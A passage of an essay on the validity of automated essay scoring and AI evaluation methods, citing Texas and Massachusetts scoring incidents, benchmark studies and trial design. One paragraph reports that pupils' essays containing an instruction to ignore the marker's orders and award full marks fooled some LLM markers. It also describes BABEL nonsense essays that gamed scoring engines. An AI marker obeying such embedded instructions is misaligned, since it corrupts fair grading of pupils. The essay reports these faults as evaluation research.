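- The standardised mean difference should be below 0.15. This is the gap between the engine's average mark and the raters' average, divided by the standard deviation of the marks.

The framework also calls for evidence on the consequences of automated scoring for test takers as a whole and for subgroups. None of these three overall figures can provide that evidence.

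Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between the two sets of marks) / (average squared difference if the marks were paired at random).

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and chance agreement gives 0. Because the formula squares the differences, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. Suppose a rater gives four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and an engine gives them 2, 2, 3 and 3. The average squared difference is 0.5. Shuffling the engine's marks among the essays would give 1.5 on average, so kappa is 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67, and the engine just fails. The correlation between the same marks is 0.89. Kappa is much lower because it drops when the engine uses a narrower range of marks than the rater, here 2 to 3 instead of 1 to 4.

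The usual argument for 0.70 is that, at that correlation, the engine accounts for about half the variance in the human marks (0.70² = 0.49). This does not establish that half is enough for any particular decision. Liu, Brew and colleagues call the choice of a kappa threshold "rather arbitrary" in *Automated Scoring of Constructed-Response Science Items* (2014).

All of the Texas questions passed in spring 2024. On the scale for ideas, which adds two raters' marks to give a score from 0 to 6, kappa was at least 0.86 in every grade. Even so, the engine's score matched the raters' exactly on only 49% to 59% of essays, depending on the grade, and differed by two or more points on 7% to 13%. Two human raters marking the same essay from 0 to 3 for ideas also chose the same mark only 60% to 69% of the time. These differences matter little when a state checks whether its fifth-graders write better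 than last year's, because most of them cancel out in an average. They can still decide the result for a pupil one point below the pass mark.

### What kappa leaves out

Kappa compares the engine with the marks of fallible raters, so sloppy rating can make a good engine look bad. ETS researchers have proposed a measure that corrects for this, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error, or PRMSE. It uses an essay's true score T, which is the average mark the essay would get from an unlimited number of raters. PRMSE is the share by which the engine's mark M reduces the squared error in predicting T, compared with giving every essay the average mark. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, write it as

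PRMSE = ρ² − ρ²(1 − γ)² − δ².

- ρ is the correlation between M and T. Researchers estimate it by dividing the engine's correlation with one rater by the square root of the correlation between two raters.
- γ is the standard deviation of M divided by ρ times the standard deviation of T. It equals 1 when the engine's marks have the spread that makes the squared error smallest.
- δ is the average of M minus the average of T, divided by the standard deviation of T. It shows how generous or harsh the engine is overall.

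Suppose an engine has ρ = 0.9, γ = 1 and δ = 0, which gives a PRMSE of 0.81. A software change then raises every mark by half a standard deviation. PRMSE falls to 0.81 − 0.5² = 0.56, but the correlation is still 0.9 because a constant shift doesn't affect it. A university that admits the top 100 applicants would still admit the same people, but a school with a fixed pass mark would pass many pupils who should have failed. A shift this large would exceed the limit on the standardised mean difference, while a shift right at that limit would lower PRMSE by only about 0.02 or 0.03.

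Casabianca and colleagues mention one test question on which kappa was 0.86 and the standardised mean difference 0.01, both well within the usual limits, while PRMSE was only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the example is weak evidence that a high kappa can hide a very poor engine. If the engine and raters make independent errors, a kappa of 0.86 with nearly equal averages implies a PRMSE of at least about 0.43 on the same essays. One possible reason is that PRMSE requires essays with more than one human mark, which are often a small subset. In the main data of the same study, only 568 of 11,532 test takers had two. Evaluators who find such a conflict should collect more double-marked essays before trusting either number.

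That study's main experiment tested how much a poor PRMSE matters to test takers. The researchers chose one writing question from a test that helps decide which pupils need English-language support, and deliberately made the engine's marks on it worse. The question carried 4.7% of the points on the full test and 8.7% on the short one. The table gives the share of pupils who reached the same performance level as they would have with human marks.

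| Engine's marks on one question | PRMSE | Full test | Short test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.986 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Random noise added | 0.464 | 96.8% | 90.0% |
| Every mark raised | 0.661 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Marks spread too widely | 0.678 | 99.3% | 98.7% |

With the noisiest marks, one pupil in ten changed level on the short test, compared with about one in 30 on the full test. Spreading the marks too widely had almost no effect on pupils' levels, although it lowered PRMSE nearly as much as raising every mark did. A PRMSE threshold alone would therefore be no safer than a kappa threshold alone. Whoever approves an engine should also simulate the final results and count how many pupils would move across a cut-off.

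### Different groups of pupils

An engine can match raters on average while marking one group too harshly and another too generously. The Texas Education Agency checked for this by sex, race or ethnicity, family income and whether pupils were still learning English. The gap between engine and raters, averaged over the essay questions, was at most 0.04 standard deviations in every group. One short-answer question narrowly failed the agency's test of exact agreement for boys and for English learners.

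Averages across questions can hide larger gaps on single questions. On conventions in third grade, the engine scored white pupils 0.15 standard deviations lower than the raters did, which is at the limit, but Latino pupils only 0.08 lower. The agency's tables show no sign that the engine systematically gave poorer pupils or English learners lower scores than the raters did. The tables can't show that the raters were fair, because they only compare the engine's scores with the raters' scores.

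Language models may behave differently from older engines. The education think tank FutureEd describes research in which ETS had GPT-4o mark essays without showing it any marked examples. It marked Asian American students more harshly than human raters did. Some older engines had given Asian students higher marks than human raters did.

One suggested cause is that GPT-4o seldom gave a 6, the top mark, which human raters had given to many of these students. A model can produce such a gap without detecting a student's background. If it scores every 6 as a 5, the average falls by 0.2 points for a group in which 20% of essays deserve a 6, but by only 0.05 for a group in which 5% do. In Messick's terms this is a fault in the measure, and a school that compared only the overall averages might miss it. A simple remedy, such as showing the model a few top essays, may be enough, but someone would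 have to check that it works for each group.

### Essays that mean nothing

In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and a group of students built BABEL, a program that turns a few keywords into grammatical nonsense. Commercial scoring engines gave its essays high marks. The essays had no argument, but they had long words, complex sentences and few mistakes, which are much easier for engines to measure. An essay mark is supposed to reflect whether the writing makes sense, and these marks didn't, which is an example of construct underrepresentation.

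Good results on ordinary essays can't rule out that a scoring program overrates fluent nonsense, because hardly any pupil in a field test has a reason to write it. Good results on ordinary texts also couldn't rule out the similar fault in the metric that overrated garbled translations.

The usual defence is to flag suspicious essays for human marking. The Texas engine flags an essay when too many of its words never appeared in the training essays. Raters gave zero for ideas to at least 97% of the essays with this flag, so the flag is a reliable sign of gibberish. It might also catch a BABEL essay, because such essays use rare words that children seldom use, but the agency didn't test the flag on deliberate nonsense in its study. Massachusetts has a stronger safeguard for tenth graders. According to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), a person and a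 machine each mark every tenth-grade essay.

Schools also adapt to scoring engines in less extreme ways. One Austin English teacher told The Austin Chronicle that some teachers have AI mark practice essays because a machine will mark the real ones. Pupils may benefit from the extra feedback, or they may learn to write whatever earns points. Agreement between the engine and human raters can't show which is happening. One way to find out would be to have experienced teachers judge writing that pupils do outside the test.

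### Language models as markers

A developer can now give a language model the question, the rubric and the essay instead of training a scoring engine. Casabianca and colleagues did this with GPT-4 on essays from three tests: the GRE for graduate study, Praxis Core for future teachers, and TOEFL for learners of English. The table gives the kappa for agreement with human marks.

| Test | Essays | GPT-4 | e-rater |
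|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 569 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Praxis Core | 357 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| TOEFL | 246 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

By the 0.70 rule, GPT-4 would qualify only for the GRE. On the GRE and Praxis essays, it typically scored weak essays one point too high and essays that raters had given a 6 one point too low. The comparison favoured e-rater because its developers had trained it on human marks, while GPT-4 received no examples. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

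The TOEFL results show why low agreement with one rater doesn't prove that an automated score is invalid. On a subset of essays with two human marks, the second rater's marks correlated at 0.70 with the first rater's, 0.79 with GPT-4's, and 0.84 with the average of GPT-4's and e-rater's. The subset was small, but the result is plausible because averaging two imperfect marks removes some of the error in each.

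Casabianca and colleagues argue that a language model needs more evidence than a traditional scoring engine, because nobody designed a connection between its marks and the rubric. They want developers to justify their choice of model, record the exact prompt, and report what is known about the training data and its biases. They also want experts to check whether the reasons in the model's explanations match the rubric.

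Large language models have some problems that older scoring engines don't. An essay should get the same mark whenever it is scored, but in the researchers' tests GPT-4's results varied even on the setting meant to minimise randomness. A Llama model that they had trained further was perfectly consistent. The company that owns a model may also withdraw it partway through a school year. The researchers therefore recommend regularly having the model re-mark a fixed set of essays, as exam boards do with human raters.

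A pupil could also write an instruction in the essay telling the model to ignore its orders and award full marks. In the researchers' tests, this worked on some models and failed on others. No human rater would follow such an instruction, so a high mark obtained this way clearly shows a fault in the measure.

Their list also includes the consequences of scoring, whether by language models, traditional engines or human raters. Developers should study intended effects, such as changes in teaching, and unintended ones, such as anxiety or lost access to education. They should then compare the effects of human marking with those of machine marking. This comparison applies Messick's distinction in practice. If pupils suffer the same harm under both kinds of marking, the machine did not cause it, and the next places to look are the rubric, the test and the policy.

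### The zeros in Texas

Texas redesigned its tests in 2023 to include six to seven times as many written answers. Before the spring 2024 tests, The Texas Tribune reported that the state expected an automated scoring engine to save $15 million to $20 million a year on marking them. The state education agency later told The Austin Chronicle that the actual saving from 2023 to 2024 was about $9.8 million. Lower marking costs let the state have pupils write more and answer fewer multiple-choice questions.

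In spring 2024, the engine alone scored about 72% of 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. People scored the rest, which included a random sample of about 10% and answers flagged by a statistical model because the engine's score would probably differ from a person's. Disagreement was more common among the flagged answers. On tenth-grade conventions, the engine and raters agreed exactly on 59% of the random sample but on only 27% of the flagged answers.

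School leaders were already suspicious after the engine's first, limited use in December 2023, when more written answers across the state got zero. After the spring tests, the Dallas superintendent said 45% to 50% of pupils, depending on the grade, had scored zeros, according to NBC DFW's *Superintendents question automated grading system, giving thousands of students zeros*.

The agency replied that the cause was a new rubric. Before the redesign, only a pupil who wrote nothing got zero. Now an essay can get zero if it is off-topic or lacks structure and evidence, even if its grammar is perfect. The agency added that most pupils who took the December tests were retaking the exam after a low mark, so they differed from the usual population. That explanation does not fit the Lewisville district, where pupils on an altered timetable took the test for the first time in December and zeros also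 rose sharply.

The rubric, the pupils and the marking method all changed between years, so a year-to-year comparison can't separate their effects. The random sample from spring 2024 is much better evidence, because the engine and the raters marked the same essays. The table gives the percentage of those essays that got zero for ideas.

| Grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
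| Human raters | 27 | 24 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 22 | 32 | 23 |
| Engine | 26 | 18 | 38 | 27 | 20 | 19 | 28 | 21 |

Human raters gave more zeros than the engine in every grade, so replacing the engine with them would probably have made the superintendents' problem worse, at least that spring. The result doesn't prove that the engine was equally lenient in December, when it had less training.

The table also leaves out essays that got an automatic zero without any human check, which were about 10% of all essays and nearly 16% in third grade. Most of these were shorter than nine words or at least 80% copied from the test materials. The agency chose these rules, and most of the zeros are probably right. But a pupil who copies a long passage and adds two good sentences could lose points that a rater would have given. The agency could find out how often this happens by having people mark a few hundred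 of these essays each year.

For most of the zeros, Messick's distinction therefore applies to the rubric itself. A state may decide that good writing requires evidence and give low marks to essays without it. However, under the Texas rubric, a pupil who gets zero for ideas must also get zero for conventions, so a pupil can write a flawless essay on the wrong subject and receive the lowest mark for grammar. That mark is invalid as a measure of grammar, whether a person or a machine assigned it.

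### Rescoring and school ratings

Families and districts in Texas can pay $50 to have a person rescore a test, and the fee is refunded if the score rises. According to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025), the Dallas district submitted 5,420 tests in 2025, and 35% received higher scores. The year before, about 43% of more than 4,600 did. Statewide, about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests had been submitted for rescoring by the time of the report, and 28% of those scores had changed.

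At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 tests came back with higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing English to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period with the basketball team.

These percentages don't show how often the engine is wrong. As the agency pointed out, districts choose tests whose marks they expect to rise, so the tests are not a random sample. Marks also can't go down. In the random sample of 2024, the engine and the raters gave different marks for ideas on about 46% of essays. If the human mark was higher in half of those cases, a human re-mark would raise the mark of 23% of randomly chosen essays and lower the mark of 23%, but a process like the one in Texas would record only the gains. The comparison is rough, because the sample is from another year and covers only part of the mark. Still, careful selection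 could easily raise the share that gain from 23% to 35%, even if the engine were unbiased.

The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Scores rose on 85% of roughly 450 third-grade tests from Dallas, and nearly 40% of all 450 rose by four or more points out of ten. Statewide, about 70% went up. In the 2024 sample, the engine's and the raters' scores for ideas differed by two or more points on only 7% of third-grade essays. Dallas may have been very good at finding the worst errors, or something may have gone wrong with the third-grade question. The state's random sample from 2025 would show which explanation is right.

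Some districts had sued over the scoring and lost in July 2025. The judge wrote that rescoring can show whether engine and rater agreed, but "not necessarily which one was 'right'". That is a fair point about a single essay. Over many randomly chosen essays, though, the direction of the disagreements would show whether the engine is harsher than people. The average of several expert marks would also be a better standard than the engine's score or a single rater's.

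Pupils' marks help determine each school's rating, from A to F. If a school fails five years in a row, the state must close it or replace the district's elected board. Michelle Rinehart, superintendent of the small Alpine district, objected that the ratings make no allowance for error in the scores. Her objection is to the decision rule and would apply equally to human marking.

In Arlington, rescoring changed school ratings. According to Arlington ISD (2025), the state left the district's 4,370 rescore requests out of the ratings it published in August 2025. It included the results after an appeal, and six schools received better grades in December. In a letter quoted by Arlington ISD, the agency admitted that several schools had "received inaccurate A-F ratings". The fault was partly administrative, because the state had left out marks that were already under review. In 2026 the district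 submitted 3,268 writing answers for rescoring, and 22% received higher scores.

The appeals process also distorts scores. If two equally good markers each make errors with a standard deviation of one point, keeping the higher of their marks for an essay adds 0.56 points on average. Districts that appeal widely therefore gain over those that don't. At $50 for each test whose score didn't change, the 2025 appeals would have cost Dallas about $176,000, and the principal of the Dallas high school doubted that parents there would risk the fee. In Messick's terms, a district's willingness to pay adds construct-irrelevant variance to its schools' ratings. The state could remove it by re-marking every essay close to a cut-off in every district and using the average of the marks.

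More ratings changed in 2026, evidently because software much simpler than an essay engine had misjudged answers. The Texas Tribune reported in September that a manual review had given extra credit to about 27,200 pupils, 1.7% of the exams reviewed, and raised the ratings of nine schools and five districts. The agency said that the essay engine had marked none of these answers. Each was a word, a number or a short phrase, marked by fixed rules. A spokesperson gave "ferst" for "first" as an example of what reviewers might accept. If the question tests reading, marking that answer wrong lets spelling affect a reading score, which is a fault in the measure.

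### The error in Massachusetts

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state test did not match their essays. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored three of the essays. She told Boston.com that two of the original scores seemed to be off, one by one point and the other by two, and that she gave a six to the third essay, which had received zero out of seven (*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*).

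The district alerted the state, whose contractor found a technical fault and re-marked the affected essays. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays across 145 districts had the wrong mark. The state corrected the problem in early August, before families received their full reports.

This was a fault in the measure by any definition, since no policy or rubric called for those marks. Standard validation would probably have missed it. Even if all 1,400 essays had lost six points, the state average would have fallen by only about 0.01 points. In grades 3 to 8, people check 10% of the machine's marks. If the errors were spread evenly over those grades, people would have seen about 140 of the faulty marks among the roughly 75,000 they checked, and could easily have mistaken them for ordinary disagreement between markers.

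The teacher knew how these pupils usually wrote, which neither the contractor nor the raters did. Massachusetts gives districts a period each summer to report marks that look wrong, and in 2025 this worked as intended. However, it depends on a teacher having time to look. A state could also compare each pupil's essay mark with their earlier marks and the rest of their test, and have a person review the largest drops before results are released.

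## How evaluation can include people and their circumstances

Before a score does any harm, evaluators of AI systems can look for the kind of knowledge the teacher in Lowell had. Methods range from an afternoon's discussion with users to a months-long trial.

### What benchmark developers do now

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that more than half of the benchmarks used a contested definition of what they measured, or gave none. Slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites the review's finding that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores. So a reader often can't tell what a score measures, or whether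 the difference between two scores is due to chance.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety concepts such as bias. They ranked the models on each benchmark and calculated the Spearman correlation between the rankings for every pair of benchmarks. Two bias benchmarks should rank the models similarly, while a bias benchmark and a reasoning benchmark should agree less. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the median one and four whose results depended heavily on answer format, which left 48.

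Benchmarks for the same capability agreed, but mostly no more than benchmarks for different capabilities, so "knowledge" and "reasoning" scores may reflect much the same ability. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, many correlations were near zero or negative.

How a benchmark was scored could matter more than its subject. When the researchers predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they both used an LLM judge, only the shared judging method raised the correlation (coefficient 0.53, against −0.06 for a shared concept). This looks like what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance.

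Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question is who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial model releases, so a buyer who wants a fairer model may choose one that is only better at reasoning.

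Weak correlations don't prove that the safety benchmarks are bad, because bias may be several different things. The strong correlations between capability benchmarks may come from a general ability that helps with everything. More importantly for a buyer, the study compares benchmarks only with each other, so even perfect agreement among them would not show that anyone is better off using the top-ranked model.

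### Deciding what to measure

In *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, Liao and Xiao argued in 2023 that evaluation should start from what people need in real use, and that evaluators have to trade realism against cost. A scripted test is cheap but leaves out most of what happens in real use, while a study in a working hospital is realistic but slow and expensive. Evaluators should therefore use several methods and be open about the trade-offs of each. It makes sense to begin with the cheap methods, so that metrics that fail there are ruled out before any study involving patients.

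The step that takes the least effort is to define what the evaluation should measure with the people the decision will affect. This takes a few interviews or workshops and produces a written definition with examples. It can show that a metric measures the wrong thing, but not how well any system performs.

Thomas and colleagues want a definition that an independent researcher could apply consistently. They find it easier to start with examples of bad results than good ones. They know of few published studies that define a construct this carefully. In one, a company's staff noticed people using its recommendation system in ways the designers had not expected. Researchers who study users then worked with those who analyse data to define new goals and ways to measure them.

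Suppose a hospital wants a tool that summarises the night's patient notes for the doctor who takes over in the morning. The supplier uses an LLM judge to score each summary for "completeness". Doctors might call a summary incomplete if it leaves out a fact that would change the day's treatment. Nurses might also call it incomplete if it omits that a patient can't eat without help, and patients might do so if it omits that they have refused a procedure. A summary clearly should include a penicillin allergy and can leave out a normal blood test from three years ago, but staff would have to decide about borderline cases, such as a worried phone call from a relative.

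### Checking the metric before involving users

Defining the construct is the first of Thomas and colleagues' six principles for checking an evaluation. The hospital could apply the other five to the supplier's judge.

- Theoretical consistency: the score should move in the direction that the definition implies. Adding an important fact should never lower it. If the score also rewards brevity, the two parts may work against each other, and a single total would hide that.
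- Reliability: the hospital runs the judge twice on the same summaries, then on different samples of patients, then with trivial changes to the prompt. Research that Thomas and colleagues cite found that changing one character in a prompt can alter a model's response.
- Concurrent validity: the score should agree with other measures of the same thing, such as a pharmacist's check for missing medicines. Agreement means little if both simply reward long summaries.
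- Predictive validity: the score should agree with the judgement of the doctors who took over the patients and found out what the summaries had left out.
- Examination of individual cases: someone who knows both medicine and evaluation reads the results one by one. In a study of LLM judges for search, the overall figures looked reasonable, and only a close reading revealed that matching keywords could fool the judges. Thomas and colleagues accept that some error will always remain, partly because the experts are sometimes the ones who are wrong.

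Evaluators can test predictive validity with little effort through controlled degradation, which means making outputs worse on purpose and checking whether the scores fall. The hospital could delete one important fact from each of 200 good summaries. If the judge scores the damaged version lower than the original in 180 of the 200 pairs, it has missed one omission in ten.

That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. The hospital should also delete an unimportant sentence of similar length from each summary. If the judge lowers the score just as often, it is probably reacting to length. Deleting one, two and then four facts shows how the score responds to larger faults. A judge that lowers the score only when four facts are missing may be good enough to reject a very poor tool, but it would not catch a single missing allergy.

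Real failures can also supply test material. At Microsoft's Bing, experimenters and evaluation experts reviewed a set of past experiments, some with known bugs, and labelled each one good or bad for searchers. Analysts could then check whether a metric distinguished the good experiments from the bad ones. A hospital could test a metric in the same way, using old handover notes whose omissions had led to an incident.

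How to summarise such tests depends on the decision. At Microsoft, Thomas and colleagues found that results on pairs helped them choose metrics for comparing versions of a system, while accuracy on single results helped them choose metrics for finding faults. The hospital needs to measure accuracy on single results if it wants the judge to flag summaries for a doctor to check.

### Studies with users and randomised trials

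A metric that passes all these tests still does not measure what doctors do with a summary. The medical-assistant trial showed that a model's own score can predict its users' results poorly. A small user study needs a few dozen people and realistic tasks with known right answers. It records what participants decide, how long they take and what they overlook.

Studies like this can also find effects that the score doesn't measure. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes a workplace study of generative AI in which researchers observed employees. The employees took on more kinds of work, handled several AI-assisted tasks at once and had more intense and fragmented days. Managers who looked only at test results might have expected them to save time.

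To find out whether the tool caused such a change, the hospital needs a randomised trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for trials that randomly assign people to have access to AI or not, then measure their performance, behaviour or wellbeing. Such trials have problems that drug trials seldom have. People in the control group may use a chatbot on their own phones, colleagues may share its answers, and the supplier may update the model halfway through. To address these problems, researchers can monitor use, keep the same model version throughout and randomise whole teams instead of individuals.

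The guidelines include a template for reporting the result. For the hospital, a completed claim might read: "Among 240 junior doctors on adult wards, access to version 3 of the tool cut the time spent preparing for handover by 6 minutes (95% interval 2 to 10), compared with reading the full notes, over eight weeks." The researcher adds that any wider claim needs more evidence. A supplier who advertises "saves doctors time" would have to fill in all these details, and readers would easily see any that were missing.

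For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines replace the usual significance threshold of 0.05 with 0.005, which requires much larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial needs about 175 people per group at the usual threshold and 296 at the stricter one. Randomising whole wards increases the number further, because doctors on the same ward tend to have similar results. With 20 doctors per ward and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' results, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, giving about 577 per group. Few hospitals have that many doctors, so several would have to run the trial together.

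The strict threshold suits claims of benefit, but a hospital that waited for equally strong evidence of harm before withdrawing a tool would leave patients exposed to it for too long. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines produces better studies.

### Monitoring after launch

A trial is usually too small to reveal rare harms. If one summary in 2,000 leads to serious harm, a trial with 1,000 summaries will probably include no such case, but a hospital that produces 100 summaries a day would have about 18 a year. Field monitoring uses logs, complaints, incident reports and repeated checks of random samples to find these harms and to detect changes in the tool or its users.

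Incident reports alone give a poor estimate of how often harm occurs. Schwartz and Waters warn that incident logs and feedback buttons tend to reveal problems late and miss some people's experiences. If staff recognise and report one harmful summary in ten, the hospital will receive about two reports a year instead of 18. A fall in reports may mean the tool has improved, or that doctors have stopped comparing summaries with the notes. The hospital can find out which by having someone check a random sample of summaries every month.

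### CIRCLE and FRAME

Few organisations have the staff to do all of this, and the studies they do run are often too different to compare. Two related proposals are meant to solve these problems. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) sets out six stages, each producing a document for the next, and illustrates them with the example of schools considering a chatbot for teachers and pupils.

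1. Contextualize: evaluators ask teachers, school leaders and the community what worries them. In the example, they worry that people will let the chatbot think for them. The result is a brief that names this concern "over-reliance" and describes the setting.
2. Identify: evaluators turn the concern into something they can observe, such as teachers checking less of the material they use, and plan how to test it.
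3. Represent: teachers with different experience, from different schools, use the chatbot in realistic trials, alongside automated tests of the same situations. Evaluators also recruit people who don't use AI, so that the results don't describe only enthusiasts.
4. Compare: evaluators measure how often teachers check a chatbot-written quiz against what pupils are supposed to learn, and relate this to chat transcripts and pupils' results.
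5. Learn: participants help to interpret the findings, and evaluators write them up in plain language for the people who have to decide.
6. Extend: schools keep monitoring use and learning, from single classrooms up to the district, and revise the original questions when circumstances change.

Schwartz and colleagues use the school case as an illustration and report no results from it. The case shows how hard the fourth stage is. Teachers may check fewer quizzes because they rely on the chatbot too much or because they have learned that its quizzes are good, and the number of checks doesn't show which. To measure appropriate reliance, evaluators would have to plant errors in some quizzes, count how many the teachers catch, and correct any they miss before pupils see the quizzes.

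FRAME, the forum that Schwartz and Waters describe, is meant to spare each organisation the cost of building its own laboratory. Its members first work with a sector to design realistic tasks. For example, a transport company might want to know which steps in planning routes and notifying customers still need a dispatcher. Large panels of people then do the tasks remotely with commercial AI systems and report where they got stuck, ignored the AI or went back to their old methods. Scripted chatbot sessions cover the same tasks without people. Human scorers and an LLM judge apply the same criteria to both sets of records.

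This design could separate the effect of how people use the system from the LLM judge's scoring errors, which ordinary benchmarks mix together. Suppose human scorers find that 90% of the scripted sessions succeed and 60% of the panel's sessions do. The 30-point gap comes from how people use the system. If the LLM judge puts the panel's success rate at 75%, it overrates those sessions by 15 points.

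In the last step, a "metrics hub" turns the records into six groups of published indicators:

- who uses a system and how much
- how it fits into their tasks
- how well it works for different groups
- early signs of harm
- its value to the organisation
- longer-term effects on culture and society

FRAME is still building this infrastructure and has published no results from it. It has deliberately left the exact formulas open. Its panels will work on recreated tasks, so a company would still need some evidence from its own workplace.

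### Reporting what a score may be used for

Good evidence helps a buyer only if it stays with the score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool that gathers published results and shows what information is missing from each. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

The tool traces every score to its exact origin. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced questions in one version of the test, MATH-500, as reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Four signals help readers interpret the score: whether anyone could repeat the test, how fully the benchmark's developers have documented it, who reported the result, and whether the result is comparable with others.

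Of the results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, and 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, so a single published score may depend heavily on who ran the test.

Researchers can open the technical details, while other readers get three short notes on what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. The hospital could write the same notes for its LLM judge. The judge estimates how many treatment-changing facts a summary omits. Its main caveat is that the hospital has tested it only on adult wards and it doesn't detect wrong doses. It is intended for comparing versions of the tool. The hospital should add that nobody may use the judge to clear an individual summary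 without a doctor's check.

A card like this lets a buyer see when someone is using a score for a purpose that nobody has tested. It does not make the score valid, because Reuel and colleagues give no grades and a developer could fill in every field for a benchmark that measures the wrong thing.

### What the hospital would have to show

The hospital lists the claims its use of the tool depends on, following Kane's advice to write out each inference. It also decides in advance which results would stop the launch, because people who have already paid for a tool can easily explain away a bad result.

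| Claim | Evidence | Result that stops deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The LLM judge notices missing facts that matter | 200 summaries, each with and without one such fact | It misses more than 10 of the 200 omissions |
| Dangerous errors are rare | Doctors compare 300 random summaries with the full records | Two or more dangerous errors |
| Doctors decide as well with summaries as with full notes | Simulated handovers with 40 doctors, some with planted errors | Clearly more wrong decisions with summaries |
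| The tool saves time, including time spent checking | Wards receive it in random order | No saving in total time |
| No group of patients gets worse summaries | Extra checks for groups such as patients who need interpreters | Clearly more dangerous errors in any group |
| The results still hold after an update | The first two checks again, plus incident reports | A failed check, or serious harm traced to a summary |

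If the judge fails the first test, the hospital can still use the tool, but staff will have to monitor the summaries instead of the judge. Failures on the other tests are problems with the tool itself.

The limit of two dangerous errors is a compromise. A tool that makes a dangerous error in one of every 100 summaries would fail this check about 80% of the time, and a tool that makes one in every 1,000 would fail about 4% of the time. The hospital should also have doctors check 300 handover notes written by staff. If those contain four dangerous errors, rejecting a tool with two might leave patients with the worse option, so the limit should take staff errors into account.

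The simulated handovers can detect only fairly large increases in wrong decisions. If each doctor handles ten cases with summaries and ten with full notes, the hospital has 400 decisions of each kind. It could probably detect a rise in wrong decisions from 10% to 17%, but not from 10% to 12%. A smaller rise might still harm many patients over a year, so the hospital needs to keep checking after launch.

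### Whether this is practical

AI models change faster than researchers can finish trials, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges. By the time the hospital has results for version 3, the supplier may offer only version 5. Some findings will still apply to later versions, though. If doctors opened the full record for only one summary in ten, more polished summaries are unlikely to make them check more often. The hospital can also rerun the trial's cases on each new version and repeat the study with doctors only when the summaries change substantially. This is reasonable for a routine update, but not if the supplier replaces the written summary with a chatbot.

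In ordinary use, it is hard to tell whether errors fell because of the tool, a quieter season or new staff. Introducing the tool in stages, in random order, largely solves this. With 12 wards, the hospital could switch on the tool in three more each month. In the second month, it could compare six wards that have the tool with six that do not, during the same flu outbreak. Another hospital may still get a different result because its records and staff are different, so a general claim should rest on tests in several places rather than on one hospital's results or one laboratory study.

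Nobody can foresee every consequence, and Messick did not require evaluators to do so. To catch unexpected effects early, the hospital can ask staff open questions, keep its old handover procedure ready and limit the first release to a few wards.

Limiting the release reduces the number of people harmed after the first case. If one summary in 2,000 causes serious harm, the first case will come after about 2,000 summaries on average, however many wards use the tool. But if the tool stays in use during a 60-day investigation, a hospital producing 100 summaries a day can expect three more cases, while a single ward producing ten a day can expect 0.3.

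Checking also costs less than it may seem, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on its size. By checking 300 summaries, the hospital learns nearly as much about 300,000 as about 3,000. How much more to spend depends on the stakes. If there is a 10% chance that a tool is harmful, the harm would cost £2 million and a study has an 80% chance of detecting it, the study is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × £2 million = £160,000, minus the expected cost of wrongly rejecting a good tool. With the same probabilities, a study of a tool that writes canteen menus and could do £5,000 of damage is worth at most £400, so asking a few diners would be enough.

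### Whose outcomes count

The £2 million in that calculation depends on whose losses the hospital includes. The hospital might count compensation claims and doctors' time but leave out the distress of a patient who has to repeat a painful history because the summary omitted it.

Branford and Kraft argue more broadly that a few wealthy institutions get to decide such things because they produce the most influential benchmarks. Researchers elsewhere have to score better on these benchmarks to get noticed. Buyers, regulators and journalists then treat the scores as facts, though they can seldom examine or challenge them. Branford and Kraft cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which contained too many questions about men and Western places. A developer gains little on such a test by collecting knowledge from outside the West. They call the result an avoidable structural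 injustice because it can arise without bad intentions and powerful companies could change it.

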